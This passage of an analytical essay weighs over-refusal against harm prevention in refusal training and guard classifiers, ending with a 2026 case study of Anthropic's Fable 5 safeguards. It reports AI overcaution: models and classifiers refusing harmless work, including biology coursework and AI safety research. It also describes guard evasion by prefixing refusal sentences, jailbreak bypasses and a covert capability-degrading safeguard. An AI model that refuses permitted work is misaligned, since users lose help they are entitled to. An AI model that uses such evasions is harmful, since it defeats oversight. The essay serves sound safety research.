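The side effects also depend on the training method. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) compared methods on 500 ordinary requests and a standard set of harmful ones. R2D led models to refuse most harmful requests but also many more of the ordinary ones, while SafeChain reduced wrongful refusals but gave little protection against harmful requests.

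Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause of over-refusal inside three small models (*Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention*). They trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activations to separate malicious from ordinary requests. The classifiers labeled most of 100 harmless OR-Bench prompts as malicious. Zhang and colleagues conclude that malicious and borderline harmless requests overlap inside the model, so training it to refuse the former also moves it towards refusing the latter. However, the classifiers' training data included no borderline harmless requests, so they may have learned to detect sensitive subjects rather than harm.

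One defence against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, cut their success rate against Llama 3 8B to 5.46%, but the model then refused 75.96% of harmless test prompts. To reduce such side effects, Zhang and colleagues later weighted each malicious training example according to how closely it resembles wrongly refused requests. This is cost-weighted training with a weight for each example instead of one for each class. They also trained the model to refuse after some harmful text, so that it learns to use more context than the opening of a reply. They report a better balance between the two errors, answering harmful requests and refusing harmless ones, than existing defences achieve.

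### Could cautious rules change a model's character?

In Claude's constitution, Anthropic says it currently believes that narrow training often has broad effects on a model's understanding of itself. Its example is a rule to always recommend professional help when a conversation turns to emotional topics, even when that doesn't serve the user. A model trained on this rule might conclude that it cares more about protecting itself than about helping people, and act accordingly in other situations. Anthropic gives no data with the example.

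Anthropic accepts that rules are more predictable, make violations easier to spot and leave less room for manipulation, and it prefers them where errors are severe enough. In *Claude's new constitution*, Anthropic says it replaced a list of standalone principles with a document that gives its reasons, because it expects explained principles to carry over better to new situations.

There is good evidence that narrow training can have broad effects. Jan Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that fine-tuning GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user also led it to give malicious advice on unrelated subjects. This didn't happen when the users in the training data asked for insecure code for a security class. The apparent reason for a behaviour therefore seems to affect how it spreads, as Anthropic's argument requires. But secretly writing insecure code is harmful, and a needless referral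 to a therapist is a much milder signal about character.

The experiments on refusals and confidence don't establish a change of character either. A model that refuses trivia after training on unanswerable questions may only have learned that certain questions call for refusal. Answerable examples easily corrected this, which favours the simpler explanation, although such examples could also affect character. Suresh and colleagues trained image-reading models to refuse, and those refusals also didn't spread to image descriptions. To test Anthropic's claim directly, researchers could train copies of one model on the same cautious rule, some with a good reason for it and some without, and look for self-protective behaviour in unrelated tasks.

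Trained caution might also spread in useful ways, since developers can't list every dangerous request. A few hundred safety examples cover only a tiny part of what people might ask, yet Bianchi and colleagues' models became safer on separate test prompts, so some caution must have carried over. If Zhang and colleagues are right about overlapping activations, the mechanism that causes over-refusal should also help a model refuse unfamiliar harmful requests that resemble those in its training data. Calibration spread similarly in Damani and colleagues' experiment, where overconfidence from one training set carried over to six others, but so did the better calibration of the model trained with a squared-error reward.

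It is an open question how much useful caution a model gains for each additional wrongful refusal. Over-refusal rates don't measure this because they count only refusals of safe prompts. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) uses a more suitable design, with 1,539 held-out requests that a model should refuse and 1,539 counterparts that it should answer. Repeating such a test with different amounts of safety data, and with whole categories of harm left out of training, would measure how far both useful caution and wrongful refusal spread.

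## Tests of separate guard models

Most guard models are language models that developers have fine-tuned to write a verdict such as "safe" or "unsafe". Just before writing the verdict, the guard gives every possible next word a logit, or raw score. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, turn the logits of the two verdict words into a probability:

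$$P(\text{unsafe}) = \frac{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}+e^{z_{\text{safe}}}}$$

The score is 0.5 when the two logits are equal and 0.88 when the "unsafe" logit is 2 higher. A guard that writes the more likely word therefore uses a threshold of 0.5. To block everything that scores above 0.01, an operator has to block unless the "safe" logit is at least 4.6 higher.

The threshold is the easiest place to weight one kind of error more heavily than the other, but the weighting can also be built into the training labels, as in refusal training, or into the guard's instructions. Qwen3Guard's prompt includes a safety policy and a list of harm categories. An operator could reword such a policy to make a guard stricter, but nobody can calculate the relative weight that a given wording gives to the two kinds of error.

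The Qwen team created its "controversial" label through training. They split the training data in half and trained a strict guard and a permissive one on each half by varying the mix of safe and unsafe examples. Each pair of guards then labeled the other half, and the examples on which they disagreed became "controversial". (The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes the strict guard as the one with extra safe examples, which contradicts its own finding that extra safe examples make a guard more permissive.) The label therefore marks cases where the verdict depends on how seriously one takes each type of error, and the operator settles them later by choosing strict or loose mode. How many cases get the label still depends on the two training mixes, so an operator who weighs the errors much more unequally than those mixes do can't express that by choosing a mode.

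Neither strict nor loose mode is better overall. The usual measure is the F1 score, which combines the share of harmful cases flagged with the share of flags that are correct. The largest Qwen3Guard scored 68.9 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode on the ToxicChat prompts, but 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode on the Aegis prompts. Its reported average of 90.0 over seven English prompt sets uses the better mode for each. With either mode throughout, the average would be about 86, slightly below the 87.0 of PolyGuard, an older guard. Operators need their own labeled examples to know which mode to pick.

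### A million requests

Suppose 100 of a million requests are harmful, and the model answers everything it receives. A guard catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones.

| | No guard | With guard |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests answered | 100 | 5 |
| Harmless requests blocked | 0 | 9,999 |
| Total cost at a ratio of 1,000 | 100,000 | 14,999 |
| Total cost at a ratio of 50 | 5,000 | 10,249 |

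Only 95 of the 10,094 flagged requests (0.9%) are harmful. The guard still greatly reduces the total cost at a cost ratio of 1,000, but at a ratio of 50 it doubles the total cost. The break-even ratio is 9,999/95, or about 105. An operator with a lower ratio can switch the guard off without retraining anything, or raise its threshold. If a higher threshold still caught 80% of harmful requests and flagged only 0.1% of harmless ones, the total cost at a ratio of 50 would be about 2,000, lower than in either column.

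This problem doesn't show up in benchmark results because benchmarks usually contain a far higher share of harmful prompts than real traffic does. The same guard would have an F1 score of 0.97 on a test set where half the prompts are harmful, but 0.02 on the million requests.

The rarity of harmful requests also changes the right threshold. Suppose the guard's scores are calibrated on the half-harmful test set, and real requests differ from it only in the proportion that are harmful. By Elkan's base-rate formula, a score of 0.99 corresponds to only about a 1% chance of harm. The right threshold on the guard's scale is about 0.91 for a cost ratio of 1,000 and 0.995 for a ratio of 50. The useful thresholds are all near the top of the scale, so the guard has to give requests distinct scores there.

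### Calibration of guard scores

Liu and colleagues tested nine guard models on twelve datasets and found that none was well calibrated. The table gives the average calibration error, in percentage points, for five of them, before and after two attempts to fix it.

| Guard | Requests | After temperature scaling | After contextual calibration | Answers | After temperature scaling | After contextual calibration |
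|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 28.5 | 26.3 | 25.8 | 22.7 | 19.4 | 19.1 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 22.9 | 22.2 | 20.0 | 23.2 | 20.5 | 30.2 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 16.1 | 16.1 | 15.4 | 24.0 | 22.0 | 30.6 |
| WildGuard | 14.4 | 14.0 | 24.1 | 18.8 | 18.3 | 20.8 |
| MD-Judge | – | – | – | 11.4 | 14.5 | 33.3 |

The guards were mostly overconfident. Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard gave confidences above 90% for most requests in one test set. Calibration varied widely between datasets. WildGuard's calibration error was 4.4 points on one set of requests and 33.8 on another. On jailbreak prompts, WildGuard had an F1 score of 92.8 but a calibration error of 34.9 points, so its verdicts were far more reliable than its probabilities.

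Temperature scaling divides all the logits by one number. Liu and colleagues chose that number on XSTest and applied it to the other datasets, with modest results. One likely reason is that dividing the logits only rescales the log-odds, while a different share of harmful cases shifts them all by a constant. Contextual calibration gives the guard a blank input, measures its bias towards either verdict, and corrects for it. This improved most guards' scores for requests but often made their scores for answers much worse.

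A guard's score for an answer can also depend too much on the request. When Liu and colleagues replaced answers with a blank space, Llama Guard 3 rated the blanks "safe" with an average probability of 63% after harmless requests and 16% after harmful ones, even though a blank is harmless in both cases. Such a guard might block many of the safe partial answers that a model trained on safe completion gives to risky requests.

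Newer measurements of calibration are mixed. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) trained guards to give the same verdict on reworded versions of a text. This cut the calibration error of Llama Guard models by 35–40%, but Llama Guard 3 still had an error of 23 to 29 points. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports an average calibration error of 8.75 points for its own LLaDA-Guard, the lowest among the guards it compared. Qwen3Guard was among the best at ranking harmful texts above harmless ones but was often confidently wrong. Recalibration suits a guard like this because its ranking is already good.

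Guards that reason before giving a verdict have a worse problem. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) compared two guards for images and text, one that only writes a label and one that reasons first. The label-only guard had a calibration error of 4.3 points, or 1.5 after temperature scaling. The reasoning guard scored 99.8% of cases almost exactly 0 or 1, probably because its reasoning had already settled the verdict. With false positives limited to 1%, the reasoning guard kept about a tenth of its recall. In the million-request example, a guard that lost this much recall would stop about 10 harmful requests instead of 95.

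Training can make a decision-time threshold more reliable. *UniGuard* (2026) trains a guard with an added asymmetric calibration loss, then chooses a confidence threshold on development data and refers cases below it to a person or a stronger model. The threshold remained useful on unfamiliar kinds of input. Without the calibration loss, the guard decided far fewer cases by itself under the same procedure.

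### Moving a guard's threshold

Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, measured how a threshold affects a whole system. Jev is a model that returns a probability for whatever judgment a developer specifies. They put Jev in front of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model that answers most harmful prompts, and sent the system 720 harmful prompts and the 250 safe prompts from XSTest.

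| Setting | Harmful prompts answered | Safe prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| No guard | 73.2% | 1.2% |
| Threshold 0.765 | 4.6% | 4.0% |
| Threshold 0.5 | 2.4% | 10.8% |

If these rates held in traffic where one request in 10,000 is harmful, adding the guard at a threshold of 0.765 would be worthwhile at cost ratios above about 400. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 would be worthwhile only above about 30,000, because it stops few additional harmful requests and blocks many more harmless ones. XSTest's safe prompts are deliberately confusing, so both ratios should be lower for everyday requests.

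The measurements are rough. A list of 14 phrases was used to identify refusals, and when one of the researchers read 40 replies to harmful prompts that had been counted as answers, only 34 were harmful. Tuning a threshold on so few prompts is also unreliable. Cognetti and Krishnamachari used 60% of the data to choose a threshold that would keep refusals of safe prompts at or below 10%, but the rate on the remaining prompts was 14%. Chance could explain the difference, since only about 100 of the remaining prompts were safe.

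They also tried a system that blocked prompts with high scores, passed those with low scores, and had Jev check the model's answers to the rest. The question "What is suicide?" scored 0.59 as a prompt but was no longer refused, because the answer scored only 0.03. At the same 4% refusal rate, the best version let through 3.9% of harmful prompts, compared with 4.6% for a single threshold, but this advantage disappeared on held-out prompts.

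### Harmful answers that contain a refusal

Adjusting the threshold can't correct a guard that has learned the wrong signs of harm. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) examined two datasets that developers use to train guards to judge answers. One, WildGuardMix, contains 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts, all labeled "unharmful". In the other, GR-Train, only 114 of 19,750 refusals are labeled "harmful". A guard can lower its training loss by treating an apology as a sign of safety, although an answer can apologize and then give dangerous instructions.

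Feng and colleagues took 282 harmful answers and added a refusal, such as "I cannot fulfill your request", at the start. The table gives the share of the answers that a guard caught in their original form but passed with at least one of three such refusals in front. For comparison, it also gives the share that passed with at least one of three sentences that don't refuse, such as "The capital of France is Paris".

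| Guard | Training data | Refusal added | Other sentence added |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | WildGuardMix | 37.7% | 0.7% |
| GuardReasoner 1B | GR-Train | 21.7% | 5.0% |
| GuardReasoner 8B | GR-Train | 16.0% | 5.7% |
| Llama Nemotron Safety Guard 8B | Aegis2 | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | derived from Aegis2 | 4.9% | 3.6% |

Aegis2 includes 5,200 synthetic safe answers, many of which explain a danger or suggest an alternative instead of simply refusing. This variety may explain why the last two guards hardly reacted, though the guards also differ in other ways. Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard, whose training data are not public, passed 6% to 18% of the answers after a refusal sentence, and the smaller versions did worse.

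The weakness matters most when the guard checks a refusal-trained model, because such models sometimes combine a refusal with an attempt to answer. In the experiments by Suresh and colleagues, up to a third of a model's responses did this. A guard with this weakness could miss harmful answers in the cases where refusal training had only partly worked. Feng and colleagues counted verdicts instead of scores, so a lower threshold might have caught some of these answers, but with more false positives.

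Finding the internal components that produced the error and switching them off reduced the problem without retraining. Across seven guards, the average share of missed answers fell from 16.4% to 3.4%, while the average F1 score on unaltered answers barely changed.

### Guards in African languages

*AFRIGUARD* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) tested guards on about 1,000 prompts in each of ten African languages, including Amharic, Hausa, Swahili and Zulu. Grok 3, a language model, generated harmless and harmful prompts in English for the same local situations, and Google's translation service translated them. In a Swahili example about fake charities for refugees, the harmless prompt is a question about how to register an aid organization in Goma, and the harmful one is a request for a phishing email in the name of the UN refugee agency. Native speakers checked the translations and labels.

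Nearly half of the guards had an average F1 score of 53.1% or less in the African languages. Random guessing would score around 50%, because the score averages over both classes and about half of the prompts are harmful. Llama Guard models and WildGuard mostly missed harmful prompts, while the other guards tended to flag harmless ones. Using one threshold for all languages can therefore put a different relative weight on these two kinds of error in each language. Separate thresholds could correct this, but they can't help a guard that barely distinguishes harmful prompts from harmless ones.

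General-purpose language models did better than most of the specialized guards. The best open general-purpose model, a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model with extra training in African languages, scored 90.6%. Azime and colleagues trained a 270-million-parameter guard on their own data that was competitive with models up to 30 times larger. The guard's training prompts came from much the same process as the test prompts, so it may do worse on requests from real users.

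### Guards and other defences

A guard can have few side effects simply because it does very little. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared eleven defences on six open models. They included Llama Guard, which checked the model's answers; Intention Analysis, which asks the model to work out the user's purpose first; Self-Defend, which makes the model check the request for harm before answering; and a perplexity filter, which rejects text that looks statistically unusual. The table averages results for three of the models, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen, and counts only full refusals. The ordinary requests come from real conversations.

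| Defence | Unsafe XSTest prompts accepted | Safe XSTest prompts refused | Ordinary requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.0% | 4.9% | 2.1% |
| Llama Guard | 17.5% | 4.8% | 2.7% |
| Intention Analysis | 12.7% | 9.6% | 7.2% |
| Self-Defend | 0.5% | 62.1% | 39.6% |
| Perplexity filter | 17.5% | 15.6% | 43.7% |

Zhang and colleagues recommend Llama Guard as a balance between safety and usability. It added very few refusals but stopped almost none of the unsafe prompts. On two of the six models, the share of unsafe prompts accepted rose by about two percentage points. A filter that can only block answers can't cause such a rise, so differences of this size are probably noise. Llama Guard is also the oldest guard in Liu and colleagues' comparison, and Jev stopped far more of the same kind of prompt, so this result is weak evidence about guards in general.

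Self-Defend is at the opposite extreme. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, its extra refusals of ordinary requests are worthwhile only if a harmful answer is more than 20,000 times as bad as a wrongful refusal. The perplexity filter did badly partly because it is designed to catch the nonsense strings that some jailbreaks add to a prompt, and XSTest has none.

Over-refusal benchmarks may miss some of a guard's side effects. With Llama Guard, three models' accuracy on ten-option law questions fell from 24–31% to about 10%, the level of random guessing. Accuracy on health questions also fell sharply, while accuracy on mathematics was unaffected. The guard may have blocked answers on sensitive subjects, or the test may have mishandled the guard's output.

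### When refusals add up

When a refusal-trained model sits behind a guard, a harmless request has to get past both. If the model wrongly refuses 6% of harmless requests and the guard wrongly blocks 4%, between 6% and 10% of them fail, depending on how much the mistakes overlap. Overlap also lets more harmful requests through. If the model answers 10% of harmful requests and the guard misses 5%, 0.5% get through when the errors are independent, but up to 5% do when the two tend to fail on the same requests.

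In Cognetti and Krishnamachari's test, the model alone refused three safe prompts. The guard, at a threshold of 0.5, blocked 24 others, so the combined system had 27 false positives.

Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives an early measurement of both errors in a stacked system. Meta put Llama Guard 3 around the 405-billion-parameter model, which already had safety training. It then counted violations of its safety policy on adversarial prompts and false refusals on borderline prompts. The table gives the relative changes in English, compared with the model alone.

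| What the guard reads | Violations | False refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | −76% | +95% |
| Answers | −75% | +25% |
| Both | −86% | +102% |

If the model alone produced 100 violations and 100 false refusals, checking its answers would prevent 75 violations and add 25 false refusals. Checking the requests as well would prevent only 11 more violations and add 77 more false refusals. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024) found a similar pattern with borderline questions about cybersecurity. Llama Guard 3 caused false refusals on 2% of these questions when it checked only the answers and 10% when it also checked the requests. A guard needs to see the answer to tell whether the model has already handled a delicate request safely.

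The trade-off between violations and false refusals also varied by language. When the guard read both requests and answers, violations fell by 59% and false refusals rose by 29% in French, compared with 71% and 62% in Hindi. Operators can switch Llama Guard 3 off for particular categories of harm, which in effect gives no weight to missing those harms.

A guard that reads requests should have a threshold that allows for the model behind it. Blocking a harmful request achieves nothing if the model would have refused it anyway, and blocking a harmless one costs nothing extra in the same case. Suppose that answering a harmful request costs $C$ and blocking a harmless one costs 1. If the model answers a share $m$ of harmful requests and a share $k$ of harmless ones, whatever the guard's score, the guard should block a request with a probability $p$ of being harmful when

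$$\frac{p}{1-p} > \frac{k}{mC}$$

With a cost ratio of 1,000, the guard's threshold is about 0.1% for a model that answers everything and about 0.9% for a model that answers 10% of harmful requests and 95% of harmless ones. Keeping the threshold at 0.1% for the second model would count the costs twice, once in the refusal training and again in the guard.

With such a model, the guard in the million-request example would prevent only about 9.5 harmful answers while adding about 9,500 wrongful refusals. The break-even cost ratio rises from about 105 to 1,000, so at a ratio of 1,000, a guard that was clearly worthwhile in front of an unprotected model would only break even in front of this one.

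### Comparisons on the same base model

None of these studies directly compares refusal training with a guard. A direct comparison would require two copies of one base model, one trained to refuse and the other behind a guard trained on the same labeled requests. Researchers could then vary the first model's training mix and the guard's threshold, and compare how many harmful requests each system lets through at the same rate of wrongful refusals.

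The Llama 3 report tests both safety training and a separate guard, but on different models. It varies the share of safety data in the training of the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter models, and finds that the larger one balanced violations and false refusals better. It reports the guard's effect only for the 405-billion-parameter model. Cognetti and Krishnamachari used a model that seldom refuses and didn't train a copy of it to refuse.

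Azime and colleagues used overlapping data to train a guard and to teach other models to refuse, but the guard and the refusal-trained models had different base models. They also scored the guard on its labels and the refusal-trained models mainly on another model's ratings of their answers. One result suggests that the two kinds of training teach some of the same things. They fine-tuned Tiny Aya Earth, a small multilingual model, on requests paired with suitable answers or refusals, without any safety labels. Its F1 score for classifying requests in African languages as safe or unsafe rose from 75.5% to 86.8%.

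## A deployed case: Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in 2026

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released one language model under two names. Claude Fable 5 went on general sale, while Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of organizations that defend computer systems. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the two models share weights, the numbers a model learns in training. They differ in the guard models around them, which Anthropic calls classifiers.

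Fable 5's classifiers screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for distillation, which means using a model's answers to train a competing one. When a classifier flags a request in Anthropic's apps, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers it and the user sees a notice. Anthropic reported at launch that this happened in less than 5% of sessions on average. It didn't say how many of these sessions were harmless, but if dangerous requests are as rare as in the million-request example, nearly all of the sessions must have been harmless.

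The cybersecurity safeguard works in two stages. A probe screens all traffic by reading the main model's internal activations. It passes anything suspicious to a separate language model, and the safeguard combines that model's verdict with the probe's. A false alarm by the probe alone uses only some extra computation, so the probe's threshold can be very low. Anthropic also built some priorities into the training data by weighting it towards long tasks that the model carries out by itself, because it expects these to enable widespread abuse.

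### The safety margin

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company set the classifiers to catch some requests it knew were probably benign, a group it calls the "safety margin". A request has to look very clearly safe to get through. Earlier Claude models also had a safety margin, but Anthropic made Fable 5's much larger.

The margin amounts to a low decision threshold. Anthropic hasn't published the threshold or how much worse it considers a harmful answer than a false alarm, but flagging requests with a 1 in 1,000 chance of harm would imply that a harmful answer is at least 999 times as bad. At first, Fable 5 fell back for most biology and chemistry requests, almost regardless of their individual risk, because Anthropic wanted to release it quickly, even with overly broad safeguards.

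The margin also limits what attackers can reach, which Elkan's formula doesn't account for. The formula takes each case's probability of harm as given, but an attacker can disguise a dangerous request. If the margin is wide, an attacker who gets slightly past the boundary reaches only tasks that are very unlikely to do harm. Anthropic judged that every bypass reported by the end of June was of this minor kind. Deliberate attackers are therefore a reason to set the threshold lower than the formula suggests.

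### How a fallback changes the threshold

Anthropic describes an answer from Opus 4.8 as a far better experience than a refusal. If so, a false positive does less harm, and more of them can be justified.

The costs work as they do for a partial answer, with $b$ now the share of a refusal's cost that a fallback imposes on an honest user, and $h$ the share of the harm that it still allows. Falling back is better than letting the stronger model answer when the request's probability $p$ of being harmful and the cost ratio $C$ satisfy

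$$\frac{p}{1-p} > \frac{b}{(1-h)\,C}$$

With $C = 999$, a system that can only answer or refuse should refuse above a risk of 1 in 1,000. If a fallback inconveniences honest users a tenth as much as a refusal and allows a fifth of the harm that answering would, the system should fall back above a risk of about 1 in 8,000. Using this fallback instead of a refusal would make the guard in the million-request example worthwhile at cost ratios above about 13 instead of 105, which is also about an eightfold reduction.

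The advantage disappears if $b + h$ reaches 1. Axios reported that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests, which would keep $h$ small. But $h$ isn't zero. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), a developer's blog post about the later Fable 5.1, notes that every successful attack in Anthropic's evaluations ran on the fallback model.

The value of $b$ depends on how people use the model. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* says that a conversation stays on the Opus model after a fallback unless the user switches back, so one false alarm can also affect later questions. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text that the user never typed can trigger them. Developers who use Fable 5 through Anthropic's API get a refusal by default and have to set up the fallback themselves.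 Until they do, $b$ is 1 for their users. A threshold that suits chat app users may therefore be too low for these developers.

### Complaints and outside tests

Security researchers complained about false alarms within days. SC Media quoted Valentina Palmiotti, head of offensive research at IBM's X-Force security team, as saying that Fable 5 rejected even harmless tasks such as reading a blog post. Another security researcher, Matt Suiche, told TechCrunch that asking for "secure code" was enough to trigger the safeguards.

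Companies that test models ran into the same problem. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 had fallbacks on about 8% of the tasks in Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, mostly science questions. Vals AI, another testing company, saw nearly 100% of its biology and cybersecurity questions refused. It published one set of scores that included Opus 4.8's answers and another that counted every refusal as a failure, which is equivalent to setting $b$ to 1 for a fallback.

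*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a small test by an unnamed researcher, used 120 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard set of exam questions. Opus 4.8 answered them all.

| Subject | Questions blocked by Fable 5's safeguards |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 |
| Virology | 11 of 15 |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 |
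| Mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 of 45 |

One of the blocked questions was about natural selection in giraffes. With so few questions, the difference between high-school biology and virology could be due to chance, but the classifier clearly wasn't separating schoolwork from research that could help someone make a weapon. The computer security result seems to conflict with the complaints and Vals AI's figure. This may be because the cybersecurity classifier responds to practical work but not to textbook knowledge.

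### A safeguard that users could not see

Fable 5 also launched with a safeguard against work on frontier language models, such as designing the systems that train them. Anthropic was concerned about speeding up other developers who might lack adequate safeguards. According to *Behold Mythos!*, the system made its answers to such requests less effective without telling the user, for example by modifying the prompt or steering the model's internal activations.

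The policy analyst Dean W. Ball called this "shockingly hostile". Anthropic dropped the hidden limits within about a day of the launch (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). These requests now visibly fall back to an Opus model, as requests about cybersecurity and biology do.

Anthropic called the hidden version "the wrong tradeoff" in a statement that Willison (2026) quoted. It had hidden the safeguard because people can probe a visible one for weaknesses, so a visible one takes longer to make robust. A hidden safeguard can have a narrower target and cause very few false positives. But each one may do much more harm, because a researcher may base an experiment on an answer without knowing that it is deliberately weak. In that case $b$ could be greater than 1, as with a partial answer that a user takes for a complete one. Counting false positives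 without considering the harm they do would have favoured the hidden version.

### The June and August revisions

On 12 June, the US government placed export controls on both models after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. The controls barred foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new cybersecurity classifier.

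The new classifier blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but Anthropic acknowledged that it also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Many users thought Fable 5 had become less capable. paddo writes that an outside benchmark company soon traced this impression to a classifier that was sending the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8, while the main model's weights were unchanged.

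The threshold formula makes this change hard to justify. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.8 and several other models could find the same software vulnerabilities Fable 5 had found in the Amazon report. For such tasks, $h$ is close to 1 and a fallback prevents little harm, unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards stop the request. The wider safety margin may still help against more serious attacks. Even a bypass that gave attackers nothing new could also do damage, since one had just taken the model off the market for more than two weeks.

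The next revision was less restrictive. On 7 August, Anthropic announced that it had reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its own tests. Fable 5 could now help users with topics such as lab results, symptoms and coursework. Flagged biology requests went to the newer Opus 5.

This took much more work than setting a new threshold. The biology classifier learns from written rules about which content to block. Over several weeks, Anthropic rewrote the rules to describe harmless uses in detail and asked experts for comments. It then produced new training data from the rules, retrained the classifier, and checked that it still generally caught harmful and dual-use research.

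Changing the threshold alone couldn't have fixed a classifier that scored a question about giraffes above a dangerous virology request. Anthropic says its retrained classifier is better at distinguishing harmless requests from dual-use ones. That is plausible, but the company published no miss rates from before and after the change, so outsiders can't tell how much of the 85% came from more accurate classification and how much from letting through a larger share of risky requests.

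Even so, the August announcement describes changes only to the classifier and its fallback. If Anthropic had trained the same caution into Fable 5 itself, changing it would have required retraining the main model and checking that its other abilities and behaviors were intact. Anthropic also argues that starting with a very broad classifier let it release the model weeks or months earlier than if it had waited for a precise one.

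The 85% also depends on Anthropic's definition of a false positive. Dual-use requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still triggered Fable 5's fallback, and Anthropic counts those blocks as correct regardless of who is asking. For a virologist doing legitimate work, they are false positives, and the August revision did little to reduce them.

### Different thresholds for different users

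Anthropic gives some such users different safeguards. It released Mythos 5 to its first users with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted. At launch, it also planned a programme for selected biologists that would remove the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the cybersecurity ones. It later opened a Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives approved researchers more permissive biology safeguards. A Cyber Verification Program does the same for security work.

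Approval can change the decision by reducing the share of requesters who are dangerous, even if the relative harm of the two errors stays the same. Suppose that helping an attacker is 9,999 times as bad as refusing a curious member of the public. The system should then flag a request when the chance that the sender is dangerous is above 1 in 10,000. If 1 in 1,000 of the people who send a certain virology request are dangerous, the system should flag it. If vetting reduces that share to 1 in 100,000, the system should let approved users through.

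The ratio of harms may differ too. A refusal that stops a vaccine project might do 100 times as much harm as one that disappoints a curious reader. For the vaccine researcher, the ratio is then about 100 and the risk threshold about 1%, so the system should answer even at the original risk of 1 in 1,000.

With guards, a company can set a different balance of errors for each group of users while keeping one main model, much as the bank applies one fraud model to payments of different sizes. If it relied on refusal training alone, it would need to train a separate model for each group, or have a model that reliably follows instructions about whom to trust. The arrangement depends on the vetting, because someone who gains approval dishonestly faces weaker safeguards than the general public.

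### The main model's own refusals

Only part of the caution in Fable 5 sits outside the model. Anthropic also trained the main model to decline dangerous requests, and analyses patterns of misuse afterwards. The June system card reports both kinds of error on prompts from 16 policy areas in seven languages, and the table gives the results in percent.

| Model | Harmless responses to harmful requests, no system prompt | Same, chat service | Benign requests refused, no system prompt | Same, chat service |
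|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 96.94 | 98.51 | 0.01 | 0.49 |
| Mythos 5 | 97.09 | – | 0.03 | – |
| Opus 4.8 | 97.46 | 98.79 | 0.35 | 0.49 |

The Mythos 5 figures describe the main model without the extra safeguards. It refused 3 in 10,000 benign requests, about a tenth of Opus 4.8's rate, and responded to harmful requests almost as safely as Opus 4.8 did. The UK government's AI Security Institute found that Mythos 5 partly refused to help with AI safety research in 7.2% of cases, compared with 15.5% for Opus 4.8.

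Anthropic measured Fable 5's over-refusal rate of 0.01% with the classifiers and the switch to Opus 4.8 turned on, and counted only requests that the system declined. A harmless biology question that Opus 4.8 answered would presumably not count as an error. This explains how Fable 5 could have almost no measured over-refusal while biologists found it unusable for their work.

These results are consistent with the idea that a guard can add caution in a few subjects without making the main model refuse more elsewhere. They don't show that training would have done worse, because Anthropic hasn't released a version of the model trained to decline the requests that the classifiers catch.

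Anthropic has published few miss rates, and most are for cybersecurity. On a benchmark of attacks on software inside Chrome, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 steps. Nobody tried to disguise these attacks. In another test, an automated attacker tried to get models to complete short cyber tasks despite their safeguards. It succeeded on 5% of the tasks with Fable 5 and 57% with Opus 4.8.

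Anthropic ran these tests itself, and outside results were mixed. One unnamed partner found that Fable 5 complied with none of its harmful single requests. The UK AI Security Institute got around the safeguards for single questions within a few hours, but couldn't reliably get the model to complete long tasks in its first days of testing. Anthropic's announcements give no comparable figures for biology, where a miss could do the most harm.

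### The safeguards since September

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September and again adjusted the safeguards, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Mythos 5.1 remained available only to vetted partners. Because the two models have the same weights, differences in their scores directly measure how much the safeguards reduce performance. paddo reports that the cybersecurity safeguards lowered Fable 5.1's score by 5.1 points on Terminal-Bench, a test of practical command-line work, although the affected tasks were unrelated to cyberattacks.

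Anthropic's billing rules give another hint about false alarms. As of September, Anthropic charges for requests that its biology, distillation and language-model-development classifiers block before any answer appears. It says its false positive rates are lowest in those three categories, so the rate must be higher for the cybersecurity classifier, whose blocks at that stage are free. Anthropic gives no figures for any of the four.

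Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), published on 9 November, again describes one underlying model with different safeguards, and says the company has expanded both verification programmes. On a benchmark of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% with its safeguards on, and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. That gap is much smaller than the one on Terminal-Bench, but the benchmarks differ, so it doesn't show that the safeguards have become more precise.

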